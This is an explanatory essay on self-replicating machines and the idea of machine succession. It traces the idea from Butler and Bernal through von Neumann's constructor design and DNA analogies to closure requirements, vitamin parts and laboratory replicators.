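# Self-replicating machines and the claim that silicon intelligence will replace carbon-based life

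## What is being claimed about self-replicating machines and silicon successors?

A self-replicating machine is a physical machine, or a group of machines, that builds a working copy of itself which can then do the same. Bacteria and oak trees replicate in this sense. When Taylor and Dorin (2020) reviewed the engineering in *The Next Evolution*, a chapter of their history of the subject, nobody had built a large machine that could replicate itself. They wrote that a general-purpose manufacturing machine that copies itself and collects all its own raw materials was still "a distant dream".

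Two claims about self-replicating machines are often made together. The first is that machines could reproduce themselves in the physical world, starting from raw materials, for many generations. The second is that machine intelligence will eventually replace humans as the dominant form of intelligence, which is usually called succession. Succession does not necessarily mean extinction, and in several early versions of the claim people live on fairly comfortably as something like pets.

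Writers often describe the second claim as silicon replacing carbon, which is shorthand for manufactured intelligence replacing biological intelligence. Computer chips consist mostly of silicon, and carbon forms the backbone of the molecules in living things. The terms are loose, since a robot also contains steel, copper and a good deal of plastic, which is a carbon compound. The physical material in which a mind or a computation runs, such as neurons or chips, is called its substrate. The second claim assumes that a mind able to replace ours could run on a manufactured substrate.

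### How the two claims connect

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote in *Darwin Among the Machines* that until machines have reproductive organs of their own, they are "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". The same would be true of an AI system that ran every large company and government. Its chips would still wear out, and the replacements would come from factories where people work, powered by grids that people maintain. If the people disappeared, the system would last only as long as its spare parts. Even a machine that repairs itself needs new parts, which something has to make. A lasting succession therefore needs an industry that reproduces itself without people, and the first claim concerns whether such an industry can exist.

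Self-replication and succession are less closely connected than they may look. Machines could dominate people while still depending on them, as Butler described. In his account, humans would be to the machines what dogs and horses are to humans, and the machines would treat them well because they needed them. Replication also need not lead to succession, since a machine that turned lunar soil into copies of itself might be no more intelligent than a weed. Humanity could also lose without any successor arriving. Taylor and Dorin warn that very simple physical replicators, if they could evolve, might starve the existing ecosystem of matter, energy and living space before developing any complex or intelligent behaviour.

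### Four questions with separate answers

In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, Taylor and Dorin describe the barriers to physical self-replication as "chiefly technical and economic rather than theoretical". They expected significant progress over several decades but probably no working system soon. Sustaining replication is harder, because a machine that makes one good copy may still fail to start a lineage. The machines have to keep finding energy and materials, survive damage, and deal with machines that stop working. Several designers they review pointed out that a population of machines would clog its surroundings with waste unless it recycled old parts.

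Even if machines could do all this, whether machine intelligence would then replace ours would depend on what they can do besides copying, what goals they have, and how much control people give up to them. People who expect machines to succeed us also disagree about whether that would be good. Butler thought the supremacy of machines certain and, at least in the voice of his letter, urged his readers to smash every one of them. More than a century later, the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to it. Whether the outcome is good may also depend on facts that don't affect how likely it is, such as whether the machines are conscious. In an 1879 chapter that Taylor and Dorin discuss in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the novelist George Eliot imagined machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves and supersede humanity without being conscious. To an outside observer, her planet might look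 as busy as one full of contented machine minds, but most people would think it a far worse outcome.

### What it means for a machine to copy itself

Downloading an app to a phone takes seconds and costs almost nothing, because the memory that will hold the copy already exists and only its state changes. Copying the phone itself takes mines, refineries, chip plants and ships. A computer worm that spreads between machines is a self-replicator in software, and so is an AI program that installs itself on a second server, but neither produces another computer. Work on software that replicates and evolves is more advanced, as Taylor and Dorin report, while physical replicators remain mostly concepts and prototypes. Progress in software is weak evidence for the first claim, which concerns hardware.

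Another distinction is between one machine that copies itself and a group of machines that copies itself as a whole. A lathe can shape many of the parts of another lathe, but it cannot smelt the iron or wind the motor. An industrial town with a foundry, a wire mill and a machine shop comes much closer to making everything in the town, although no single machine in it copies itself. In this sense the world economy already reproduces its machinery, since machines make nearly every component of nearly every machine. But people still drive, repair, inspect and decide, and the first claim amounts to saying that the process could continue without them. Automation has taken over one task after another, which shows that many of the tasks can be done without people, but not that all of them can. If even one essential task required people, the system would still depend on them.

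No system reproduces entirely by itself, as Taylor and Dorin stress, because copying always involves a suitable structure in a suitable environment. A machine can be very simple if its surroundings supply finished parts that only need to snap together, but it has to do far more if it starts from rock. Their own demanding definition requires a machine or manufacturing plant that, within some range of environments, collects and processes the raw materials and then makes its copy. Claims to have built a self-replicator are hard to compare without knowing what the environment supplied.

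Taylor and Dorin also sort replicators into three kinds, which a 3D printer can illustrate. A printer that only makes faithful copies of itself is a standard-replicator. If the copies instead differ slightly and pass their differences on to their own copies, the printers that copy themselves fastest gradually outnumber the rest. The original printer is then an evo-replicator, because its descendants evolve by natural selection. A maker-replicator prints more printers and also prints shoes, pipes or solar panels on request.

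People who work on these machines have different goals. Maker-replicators are attractive economically because someone can pay for one machine, send it to a desert or an asteroid, and have it become two, then four, then eight. Their designers generally regard evolution as a danger and try to rule it out, whereas researchers on evo-replicators hope for abilities that nobody designed. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose theory gave the subject a firm foundation, had in mind machines that would both manufacture and evolve. The boundaries between these categories do not depend on anyone's intentions, though. A standard-replicator becomes an evo-replicator if it makes copying errors that persist in later copies and affect how well those copies reproduce.

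Most stories of succession feature evo-replicators, because evolution might let machines develop beyond what people designed into them. But succession does not strictly require machines that evolve. A maker-replicator industry directed by a capable AI system would meet the manufacturing condition just as well, even if every machine were a perfect copy of an old design.

### The idea from Butler to Bernal

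The idea of self-replicating machines is older than the idea that they might replace us. In 1833 the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler published *The Paradise Within the Reach of All Men*, in which he proposed a small set of versatile machines, driven by wind, waves, tides and sun, that would make everything people need, including copies of themselves. Taylor and Dorin's *Afterword* (2024) recounts his financial plan, in which the number of machines grows tenfold every year. Etzler wanted to abolish work and was not thinking about machines that evolve.

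Butler applied evolution to machines in a letter that the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. He had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he reached New Zealand. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Watches, for instance, may drive clocks to extinction. He then asks what sort of creature will succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth" and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

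Butler thought this inevitable because machines had developed much faster than animals or plants ever did, and because more people every day spent their lives tending them. Both observations were fair in 1863, but people had made all the improvements, so the pace of development was little evidence of whether machines could ever manage without human invention. Butler himself wavers on this point. He writes that the birth of new machines will "remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he allows that machines may in the end develop reproductive organs, because it is in people's interest to provide them. It is also uncertain how seriously he meant any of it, and commentators still disagree about whether the letter supports Darwin's theory or makes fun of it.

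Butler returned to reproduction in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. He argued that a machine that systematically reproduces another machine may be said to have a reproductive system, and that very few machines have not come from other machines. A machine tool makes something of a different kind from itself, but Butler answered that most creatures do too: a butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. The comparison shows that reproduction can pass through several unlike stages. Butler extended it to whole groups of unlike machines, comparing a complicated machine to a city or a society. His lasting addition in *Erewhon* was the idea that the thing that reproduces might be an entire industry. But the butterfly's cycle leads back to a butterfly without outside workmanship, while in 1872 machines needed human hands at every stage of theirs. Butler conceded that machines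 had no more than the germ of a true reproductive system.

The idea that machines could evolve by natural selection, without human breeders, came from Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, in a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. Taylor and Dorin quote his sketch of a machine that makes others like itself, but with small accidental differences. In the sketch, the machines best at finding fuel tend to stay active longest. The paper was not published until 1994, and the idea reached a wide public through fiction.

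Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 and first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot", which his brother Josef suggested from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a company sells artificial workers as cheap labour, and humanity ends up extinct. The plot combines self-replication with succession, since the robots can build more robots in factories without human supervision and also replace humanity. Taylor and Dorin observe that Čapek was almost the only early writer to give serious attention to the possibility that people might control how robots reproduce. Ćirković (2021) points out in *Robot at 100* that Čapek insisted his robots had a biological substrate, so in this famous story of machine takeover, one carbon-based population replaces another. Ćirković, an astronomer, thinks the material makes no difference and finds the ending hopeful because the last human helps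 the robots to procreate and something new begins. This is a judgement about value, which a reader may reject while accepting every event in the plot.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined successors that develop from humans themselves. A person lives an ordinary bodily life for sixty to a hundred and twenty years, after which surgeons move the brain into a short rigid cylinder and connect its nerves to artificial senses and limbs. The brain might survive there for three hundred or even a thousand years. Later still, synthetic apparatus replaces the brain cells one by one, which Bernal thought would not interrupt consciousness. By the end, humanity's biological inheritance has almost vanished, though machines have never defeated humans. "Replacement" may not be the right word for this, and people who dread Butler's successors may feel differently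 about Bernal's.

In the same book, Bernal also described self-reproducing habitats, hollow globes about ten miles across and built mostly from asteroid material. A globe repairs its own shell, runs on sunlight, and reproduces by building a new globe against its outer surface until the new one can survive on its own. As the globes multiply, Bernal expects them to compete for sunlight and meteoric matter. Twenty or thirty thousand people live in each, so a whole society reproduces together with its machinery, and people remain part of the process. However, conditions in space would suit mechanised people better than organic ones, who need oxygen and food.

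Bernal suggested that people who decline to change might keep the Earth as a "human zoo", managed so well that they never notice. He gave his scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance. This was a judgement rather than a calculation, but he did describe the forces for and against a split in the species. Scientists were gaining money and independence, which favoured a split, but they also felt loyal to the rest of humanity and were recruited from it, which worked against one. He expected the forces favouring a split to grow and those opposing it to weaken.

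Butler, Čapek and Bernal did not explain how a machine could hold a complete description of itself and use it to build a copy. Bernal describes how a globe reproduces in only part of one sentence. Von Neumann began to work out an answer in the late 1940s.

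## How can a machine carry the instructions for building itself?

Von Neumann described his design in lectures in 1948 and 1949, and in 1952 he began a fuller account that he never finished. After he died, his former colleague Arthur Burks edited the material and completed the design in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). An automaton here is any machine that moves from one state to the next by fixed rules. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automata existed only on paper.

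### The puzzle of self-description

Von Neumann started from two observations that seem equally obvious but contradict each other. The first is that machines appear able to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of the product as well as rules for assembling it. The second is that living things produce others as complicated as themselves, and over many generations some of their descendants have become far more complicated.

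The difficulty is greater for a machine that builds itself. If it carries a complete plan of itself, that plan must include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann also described the difficulty in terms of size, using a grid model he worked on later. In this model, a machine fills a rectangle of α by β square cells, and its description lists the state of every cell, separated by commas. The description takes up at least 2αβ + 12 cells, so a machine of 10,000 cells would need a description of at least 20,012 cells, which cannot fit inside it. Von Neumann thought many variants of this scheme were possible but knew of none that removed the difficulty directly.

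A machine might carry no plan and instead copy its own body piece by piece. Von Neumann rejected this for several reasons. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the copier has already examined. More seriously, probing a working machine may set off its parts and change it, and copying needs an original that stays the same. He also suspected that a machine that worked out its own description by examining itself would run into logical paradoxes. He seems to have been too pessimistic about this. Taylor and Dorin report in *More Recent Developments* (2020) that Richard Laing demonstrated reproduction by self-inspection in a simple automaton model in the 1970s. A stored description may therefore not be the only way for a machine to copy itself, although some researchers doubt that self-inspection would be reliable.

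### Constructor, copier and controller

In von Neumann's first model, a machine floats among an unlimited supply of elementary parts. He described eight kinds of part in 1948. Four of them handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, an organ that welds parts together, an organ that cuts them apart, and a "muscle" that contracts when a signal reaches it. The machine catches parts that bump into it and tests each one to identify it. A part that passes on a signal, for instance, cannot be a girder.

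The description is a chain of girders. A side piece at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0, so the chain can hold any message in binary code. Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the chain that describes a machine X. At first he preferred the chain to list the steps for building X, which makes it more like a recipe than a drawing.

The design has three components. The constructor, A, takes in φ(X) and builds X from loose parts. It is a universal constructor, so it can build any machine that the fixed set of parts allows, given the machine's description. The copier, B, takes in a chain and duplicates it, whatever the chain describes. Copying is easy because B can work along the chain joint by joint. The controller, C, switches A and B on at the right times, ties the finished machine to a chain, and cuts the two loose.

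None of these components can reproduce itself. But suppose M is all three together, A + B + C, and starts with a chain describing M. One cycle then goes as follows.

| Step | What happens | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M has its description attached | M + φ(M) |
| 1 | B uses up the chain and makes three copies of it | M + φ(M) + φ(M) + φ(M) |
| 2 | A uses up one copy and builds a new M | M + M + φ(M) + φ(M) |
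| 3 | C ties one of the chains to the new M and cuts them loose | M + φ(M) and M + φ(M) |

The cycle begins with one complete machine and ends with two. In von Neumann's own version, B makes only two copies, so the offspring is complete but the parent has no description left and cannot reproduce again. Burks pointed out that a third copy solves this. In the later manuscript, B reads the description without using it up, and construction comes before copying, though the order does not affect the result.

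φ(M) describes the constructor, the copier and the controller but not itself, so there is no endless series of plans. The copier gives the offspring its own φ(M) by duplicating the original without interpreting it. The machine therefore uses φ(M) both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality* (2020), call this double use the fundamental aspect of the design.

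A workshop with an assembly robot, a photocopier and a printed manual would work in the same way. The manual contains instructions for building the robot and the photocopier but does not describe itself. The robot builds a second robot and a second photocopier, then copies the manual on the first photocopier. The second workshop now has everything the first has, including a manual.

Defining M as a machine that builds M is not circular. Von Neumann pointed out that he had specified A, B and C to work for any X, and only afterwards chose M as the X. But a constructor that can build every machine of a certain class might not belong to that class itself. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote this objection in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), together with the complaint that von Neumann obscured the point by considering only machines that start at rest. To answer the objection, one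 has to show in detail that A, B and C consist entirely of parts that A can put together. Von Neumann's 1949 lectures did not do this, and he turned to the grid model partly because it made such a proof manageable.

### The same arrangement in living cells

Cells use DNA in both of the ways that von Neumann's machine uses its chain. To make a protein, a cell transcribes a gene into a messenger molecule, which structures called ribosomes translate into the protein. Before the cell divides, other molecules copy the DNA letter by letter, regardless of what the letters mean. The DNA encodes the molecules that translate and copy it, just as φ(M) describes A and B. In both cases, copying also uses up the original. The two strands of DNA separate, and each becomes half of a new molecule.

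Von Neumann gave his lectures several years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. In an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner contrasted von Neumann's automata with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's 1944 proposal that chromosomes were both the plan of the organism and the means of carrying it out. Brenner thought Schrödinger was wrong and von Neumann right, because a chromosome describes the building machinery but cannot build anything without it.

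The comparison between von Neumann's machine and living things is limited because the machine assembles a fully formed copy, whereas an animal passes its instructions to an embryo that builds itself and is affected by its surroundings. Cells also take in food, extract energy from it and replace damaged molecules, none of which is in von Neumann's design. Still, cells are strong evidence that a physical system can combine a stored description with machinery for reading and copying it, and can reproduce for billions of years. But this evidence comes from one kind of chemistry in water, so we can infer little from it about whether motors and girders could do the same.

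### How offspring can do more than their parents

A machine that could only copy itself would be of little use, so von Neumann added a component, D, which can be any machine. Suppose D draws wire. If M receives the description of M + D, it builds a copy of itself with a wire-drawing machine attached and passes on the description of both. The offspring can then draw wire, although its parent could not. M does not have to change to build it, because a constructor of fixed size can follow a description of any length, and a copier of fixed size can duplicate it.

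This does not yet show that something complicated can come from something simple. The parent already carried a description of D, and von Neumann accepted that a description is as complex as the thing it describes. A lineage can gain abilities that nobody planned only if the description changes.

Von Neumann considered what would happen if one element of the machine or its chain changed at random. If the change is in the body of A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce completely. For example, C may no longer start B at the right moment. If the change is in the chain, the machine builds something different from itself. An altered instruction for A, B or C will probably make the offspring sterile. But if the instruction for D is altered, the offspring has a different component, D′, and can still reproduce. For example, the wire-drawing machine might now make thinner wire.

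If a change in the instruction chain makes a machine produce thinner wire, its descendants will too, because the copier duplicates the altered chain like any other. A dent in the parent's casing isn't inherited, because the offspring's casing is built from the chain, which doesn't record the dent. Copying errors in the chain therefore provide the inherited variation that natural selection needs. Von Neumann expected most random changes to be fatal, and he gave no reason to think improvements were likely.

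Separating the description from the machinery that reads it also lets evolution add to the description without changing the machinery much. *From Idea to Reality* cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote in 1979 that everything biologists had learned about evolution since 1948 tended to confirm von Neumann on this point. In his account, more complex organisms needed only longer and modified genetic instructions, not new basic biochemistry. This fits the evidence that biologists have found only minor variations of the genetic code across known life.

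### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that this kind of reproduction requires a minimum level of complexity. A machine below that level can only make machines simpler than itself, while one above it can make machines as complex as itself or more so, and the process may become "explosive". By complexity, or "complication", he meant how involved a machine's purposeful operations are, though he admitted he could not define it properly. He suggested counting elementary parts as a crude substitute. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts if there were one or two dozen simple kinds, but said he had no good estimate and that the number would depend on how one defined the parts.

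M is a counterexample to the rule that a maker must be more complex than what it makes. It is much less certain that a complexity threshold exists. One machine above the supposed threshold does not show where the threshold is, or that it is sharp. Von Neumann wrote that he could not prove his constructions optimal or his assumptions minimal. A machine that only has to copy itself does not need to be able to build every other machine, and the critic in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls universal construction "absurdly overkill" for that purpose. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* more plausibly apply the threshold to machines that can evolve; a machine that only copies itself can be far simpler.

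### Crystals, blocks and numbers

A crystal in a suitable solution grows by adding layers that repeat its pattern, and if it breaks, each piece can keep growing. Von Neumann remarked that crystals reproduce themselves by any naive definition, yet nobody is willing to count them as self-reproducing. He proposed excluding them by requiring that a self-reproducing thing also be able to undergo changes that its offspring inherit.

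In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose built a mechanical example of self-replication from specially shaped blocks, which he put on a track and shook from side to side. Loose blocks knocked against one another without linking, but when he added a pair that was already hooked together, it tilted its neighbours so that they hooked together in the same way. The number of linked pairs grew until the loose blocks ran out. The pair contributed very little to the copying, however, because Penrose had made the blocks, the shaking supplied the energy, and the shapes of the blocks determined how they would join.

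Penrose's more elaborate blocks formed chains of any length, which could in principle carry any amount of information. As Penrose discussed, this information matters to evolution only if it affects how well a chain reproduces. But his chains had no constructor that could turn a new sequence of blocks into new machinery, and the physics of the system fixed what every sequence could do. In von Neumann's design, the description also specifies the constructor that interprets it, so in principle even the language of the instructions could evolve.

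The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran into a similar limit in software. He worked with a row of squares, some containing whole numbers. At each step a number n copied itself n squares to the left or right, depending on its sign, and a collision between two numbers produced a different number. The system had reproduction, inheritance and mutation, but Barricelli complained that his numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only if another number was in a particular position. In 1953, using the computer of von Neumann's group at Princeton, he watched cooperating clusters of numbers form, compete and evolve. These clusters were more interesting, but the computer still applied the copying rule for every number.

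Taylor and Dorin observe in *The Next Evolution* that the more a machine controls its own reproduction, the wider the range of environments in which it might reproduce. They quote the writer William Poundstone, who thought it important that the know-how for reproduction lie in the whole machine and not in its raw materials. Von Neumann's design meets this standard far better than Penrose's blocks, but it too relies on ready-made parts, including muscles and welding organs. Von Neumann recognized the difficulty, saying that a theorist who chooses elementary parts as capable as living organisms has defined the problem away, while one who starts from single atoms gets lost in physics and chemistry. He offered no rule beyond common sense for choosing between these extremes.

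### The grid model and its later versions

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested to von Neumann that a grid of cells would be easier to treat rigorously than floating parts. The resulting cellular model is an endless flat grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, the same rule determines every square's next state from its current state and those of its four neighbours. One state represents empty space, and most of the others carry signals.

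Only signals move in this world. A machine builds by sending signals into an empty area to switch the cells there, one by one, into the states its description specifies. The description is a row of cells extending to the right of the machine, which reads it through a loop of cells that it can lengthen or shorten. The unfinished offspring must stay inactive, since its completed parts might otherwise disturb the construction of the rest. When the last cell is in place, the parent sends a single signal to start the offspring. Each generation can build the next at the same fixed distance, so parents and descendants do not overlap.

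In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny estimated that one machine and its description would take up about 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the day could handle. Umberto Pesavento published the first working version in 1995, with some simplifications and with 32 cell states instead of von Neumann's 29. The machine's body takes up 6,329 cells, but its description is 145,315 cells long, and one reproduction takes about 63 billion steps. At a thousand steps a second this would take two years, and nobody had yet seen it finish when Pesavento published the design. Faster software later cut the time to minutes, and in 2008 William Buckley published replicators that work under the original 29-state rule. These programs confirm that the logic works when every cell is specified, which an abstract argument about components A, B and C could not show.

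Other programmers were more interested in evolution than in construction. In the ecologist Tom Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, short programs compete for the memory and processor time they need to copy themselves, and occasional errors occur in the copying. A Tierra program needs no constructor, because the string of instructions is the whole organism and the computer runs it directly. Ray saw programs evolve that copied themselves faster, as well as parasites that could not reproduce alone and used their neighbours' copying code. But Taylor and Dorin report that, up to the time they wrote, every artificial system of this kind had produced less novelty after an initial burst.

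In his manuscript, von Neumann asked whether machines that build machines can progress from simple types to increasingly complicated ones. He had answered the question of self-reproduction with a firm yes, but he did not do the same here, because he thought the question first needed a clearer definition of a more efficient machine. His design makes such progress possible but includes nothing to drive it.

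### What the argument proves

Von Neumann showed that, given an unlimited supply of certain elementary parts, or a grid with certain rules, some finite machine can build a working copy of itself, complete with its description. It can also build other things and pass on changes in its description. This answers the objection that a self-reproducing machine is logically impossible, but it does not establish whether suitable parts exist, what they would cost, or how long a copy would take.

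The grid model makes the engineering look much easier than it is. It leaves out energy, so machines need no fuel. Matter is not conserved, so a parent machine can turn empty cells into machinery without gathering material. Nothing wears out, and the design has no way to repair damage from outside. Von Neumann left these matters out on purpose because he wanted to settle the logic before bringing in geometry, mechanics, physics and chemistry, in roughly that order. He planned several further models, including one with continuous space, but the grid model was the only one he had worked out in detail when he died in 1957.

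A physical version would have to cope with all of this and also make its own parts from materials it could find. Engineers call these requirements production closure and material closure. In his Illinois lectures, von Neumann said that by assuming ready-made parts he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half.

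## How much of themselves do existing machines reproduce?

Von Neumann set aside the problem of how a self-replicating machine would make its own parts, and most people who have built self-replicating hardware since then have done the same. Their machines assemble copies from components made in ordinary factories. For example, a robot that builds a copy of itself by joining four finished modules does not make any of those modules.

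Judging a claim of self-replication requires knowing what people supplied, what the machine did with it, and whether the copy could repeat the process without repairs or adjustments. It also helps to imagine removing parts of the process one at a time. If a factory could keep producing robots without its robot porters but not without its human fitters, its reproduction depends on the fitters.

### The kinds of closure

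A system has closure for a given need when it can meet that need itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle ask whether a system's output equals or exceeds everything the system consists of and takes in. Taylor and Dorin divide the question slightly differently, and the two accounts together cover four needs.

| Kind of closure | What the system can do | Example of a system without it |
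|---|---|---|
| Production closure | Make every part of which it consists | A robot that builds robot arms around motors from a supplier |
| Material closure | Gather all the raw materials from its surroundings | A workshop that makes all its own parts, but from steel that arrives by ship |
| Energy closure | Generate enough power, in the right forms, for the copying | A plant that runs on the public grid |
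| Information closure | Direct and control every step of the copying | A crane that waits for an operator to move it |

Closure also depends on quantity and speed. A 1980 NASA study of lunar factories examined whether a system can make all its parts, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. A workshop that can make all its parts will still run out of gears if it cuts one a week and wears out two.

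Even a fully closed system would take in ore and sunlight and give off heat, because operating in isolation would break the laws of thermodynamics. Complete closure requires only that the system find its inputs locally and handle them without help.

Production closure is hard because adding a machine to make a missing part can add more parts to the list. If a machine cannot make its own bearings, engineers can add a bearing grinder, but then something has to make the grinder's motor, spindle and abrasive wheel. *More Recent Developments* reports that the computer scientist Michael Arbib called this the "fixed point problem of components". The designer is looking for a set of machines that together can make every part of every machine in the set.

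Freitas and Merkle cite Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, begun in 1918, as a site that came close. The complex turned iron ore, timber, limestone, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines, forests and plantations into finished cars. They credit it with nearly complete closure in making cars. To reproduce itself, however, it would have had to make furnaces, presses and rolling mills, which are very different from cars. River Rouge is good evidence that one site can get from ore to a complicated machine, but people ran it throughout, and it did not build a copy of itself.

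Their evidence for information closure is weaker. They cite the many computer viruses and artificial-life programs that copy themselves unaided. A virus controls every step of its own copying, but those steps only move data around inside a working computer. None of them involves controlling a furnace, noticing that a drill has gone blunt or finding out why a batch of castings has cracked.

### Vitamin parts

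A system with only partial closure stops copying itself when it runs out of a vital input. The components it cannot make are called vitamin parts, by analogy with people, who can reproduce but have to get vitamin C from food. Typical vitamin parts, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, are light and hard to manufacture.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarizes early studies of manufacturing in space, which found that particular systems could make 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed, though none of these systems was meant to replicate. At 96 per cent, a lunar project would have to ship only 4 per cent of its material from Earth, which would greatly reduce launch costs. But a percentage by weight is a misleading measure of independence, because a robot that makes 99 per cent of its own mass but not its processor needs a chip supplier just as much as a robot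 that makes none of its parts.

Microchips head most lists of vitamin parts, the components a self-replicating machine can't make for itself, because the equipment that makes them is so much heavier than the chips. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. A replicating factory would have to build several tons of specialized equipment to obtain a few ounces of electronics. They expect molecular manufacturing to avoid this problem, because a proposed molecular arm, which exists only as a design, has about fifty parts and would weigh only about fifty times as much as its average part.

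Some engineers would keep vitamin parts on purpose. In *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, the roboticist Chirikjian (2022) proposes making beams and other mechanical parts on site and sending the computers, lasers and some chemicals from Earth. He points out that living things also depend on particular nutrients, and that a replicator is safer if its supplies have a bottleneck. This safety lasts only as long as people control the supply and the machines cannot find a substitute. A population of machines that could not sustain itself without deliveries from Earth is also not replicating from raw materials alone.

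### How much does the surroundings' share matter?

In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse introduced the term *Rahmen*, German for "frame", for everything outside a machine that its copying depends on. According to *More Recent Developments*, the Rahmen may include raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts, tools and whatever removes the system's output. The more complex the Rahmen a replicator needs, the less autonomous it is. For Penrose's blocks, the Rahmen was a supply of specially shaped blocks and someone to shake the track. For a home 3D printer, it includes electricity, plastic, motors, circuit boards and someone to assemble the parts.

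Zuse hoped to shrink the Rahmen by building machines from a few standardized parts. Will Langford and colleagues took a similar approach in 2017, with thirteen types of part for structure, flexing, electronics and motion. But Zuse also suggested leaving the control system outside the machine, which he thought was the most practical design. He conceded that people might then question whether the machine replicated itself at all. As a first step, he began building an automatic assembly machine, the SRS72, but abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked.

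A Rahmen is a list, and lists are hard to rank. It is not obvious whether a machine that needs microchips is more or less autonomous than one that needs a person to tighten its screws. Chirikjian's degree of self-replication replaces the list with a number:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of each part it receives

A high number means the system turns simple inputs into something complicated. Chirikjian suggests that a bacterium might score in the millions, if one counts its amino acids, lipids and nucleotide bases as its parts, and that the artificial replicators built so far might score in the tens or hundreds. These are rough guesses, and for some machines even "tens" seems too high. A robot made of four identical modules, for example, has a degree of four if complexities simply add up. Chirikjian regards the gap between robots and bacteria as a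 difference in degree rather than in kind, and thinks a machine that scooped up sand and cast or printed its own parts could eventually rival a bacterium.

The result depends heavily on which part is used for comparison. Suppose a robot consists of 100 brackets, each with a complexity of 1, and one computer with a complexity of 900. The total complexity is 1,000 and the average per part is about 10. Dividing the total by the average gives a degree of about 100, but dividing it by the computer's complexity gives only 1.1. Chirikjian recommends using the most complicated part when the parts differ widely. This seems right, since the low figure reflects that most of the work went into a component that arrived finished.

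It is also unclear how to measure complexity. One could count solid pieces, manufacturing steps, energy used, or the length of the shortest program that would direct the work, and these can give quite different answers. Counting parts may miss what assembly adds, because gears in a working transmission do something that the same gears in a box do not. Parts also vary, even in nature, where the amino acid glycine has far fewer atoms than tryptophan. The ratio can therefore separate scores in the millions from scores in the tens, but it cannot rank two robots that score 40 and 60. It also ignores who is in control, so a machine that copies itself unaided can score the same as one that a person steers by hand.

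Self-replication is also harder when the parts are disordered. A robot can repeat fixed movements if its parts lie in a neat row, but if they lie in a heap, it must identify each part, pick it up and turn it the right way round. Chirikjian measures this disorder with entropy, a quantity that grows with the number of arrangements in which the parts might lie. A cube can sit squarely in 24 orientations. If all of them are equally likely and only one is correct, the robot has to resolve log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of uncertainty for each cube, or about 46 bits for ten cubes. Symmetrical parts make assembly easier, because a cube that looks and works the same from every side has no wrong orientation. Walls and fences also help by limiting where parts can go. Carefully preparing the table for a demonstration therefore removes much of the difficulty. Raw ore is more disordered than a heap of parts,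 because its useful elements are mixed with everything else.

### Does industry already reproduce itself?

No single machine has production closure, but a whole industry arguably does. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes an engineer named Friedman, who calls the set of all factories in the United States an "existence proof" because together they can make more factories. He asks where else the existing ones could have come from. The United States also imports machinery, so the world economy is a better example, but the argument still holds.

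Freitas and Merkle reject the objection that an economy is not self-replicating because it contains people, who do not come from factories, and its factories would eventually stop if people stopped having children. Their first reason is that medicine might one day eliminate ageing, and then an economy run by people who never reproduced could last indefinitely. Their second is that a system that produces all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether people steer it from a distance or it runs on its own.

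Their first reason doesn't answer the objection, because factories run by workers who never age still depend on people. A workforce of fixed size would also be a problem as the factories multiply. If 1,000 people run one factory and the number of factories doubles ten times, there will be about one person per factory. Machines would then have to do almost all the work, and the argument was supposed to establish that they can.

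The second reason is better. Maize can hardly spread its seeds without farmers, yet nobody denies that it reproduces. Similarly, one may call a remotely controlled industry self-replicating if one counts the controllers as part of its Rahmen. But existing industry does not meet even this generous definition, because people do far more than control it. They also carry, fit, clean and repair things by hand, all of which machines would have to do in a remotely controlled industry. The people in a real factory are therefore both its controllers and part of its equipment, and the factory does not produce that part of its equipment.

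Industry already makes every kind of machine it uses using known materials and processes, so production closure does not require new physics. But this does not show how small such a system could be, since the only known example covers a planet, or whether machines could take over everything that people do in it.

### What laboratory machines have done

Between 1999 and 2001 Matt Moses, a graduate student at the University of New Mexico, built a machine that was meant to assemble a duplicate of itself from blocks he had designed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it in detail. The machine had 45 parts of 11 kinds, mostly cast plastic, with motors bought off the shelf. Moses listed the 410 operations it would have to perform to assemble all the parts. Its complexity is therefore 45 if measured by parts, or 410 if measured by assembly operations.

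The machine had no sensors and no control system. A person brought it the parts and moved it with a switch box. The design worked in simulation, but the real machine was not stiff enough and often could not push hard enough to snap the parts together. Moses glued some of them, so the two machines were not quite identical. Both worked, which makes one generation of assisted copying at most. Von Neumann's grid model leaves out bending and force, which caused the failure. Moses thought that better parts and a different frame could solve the problem.

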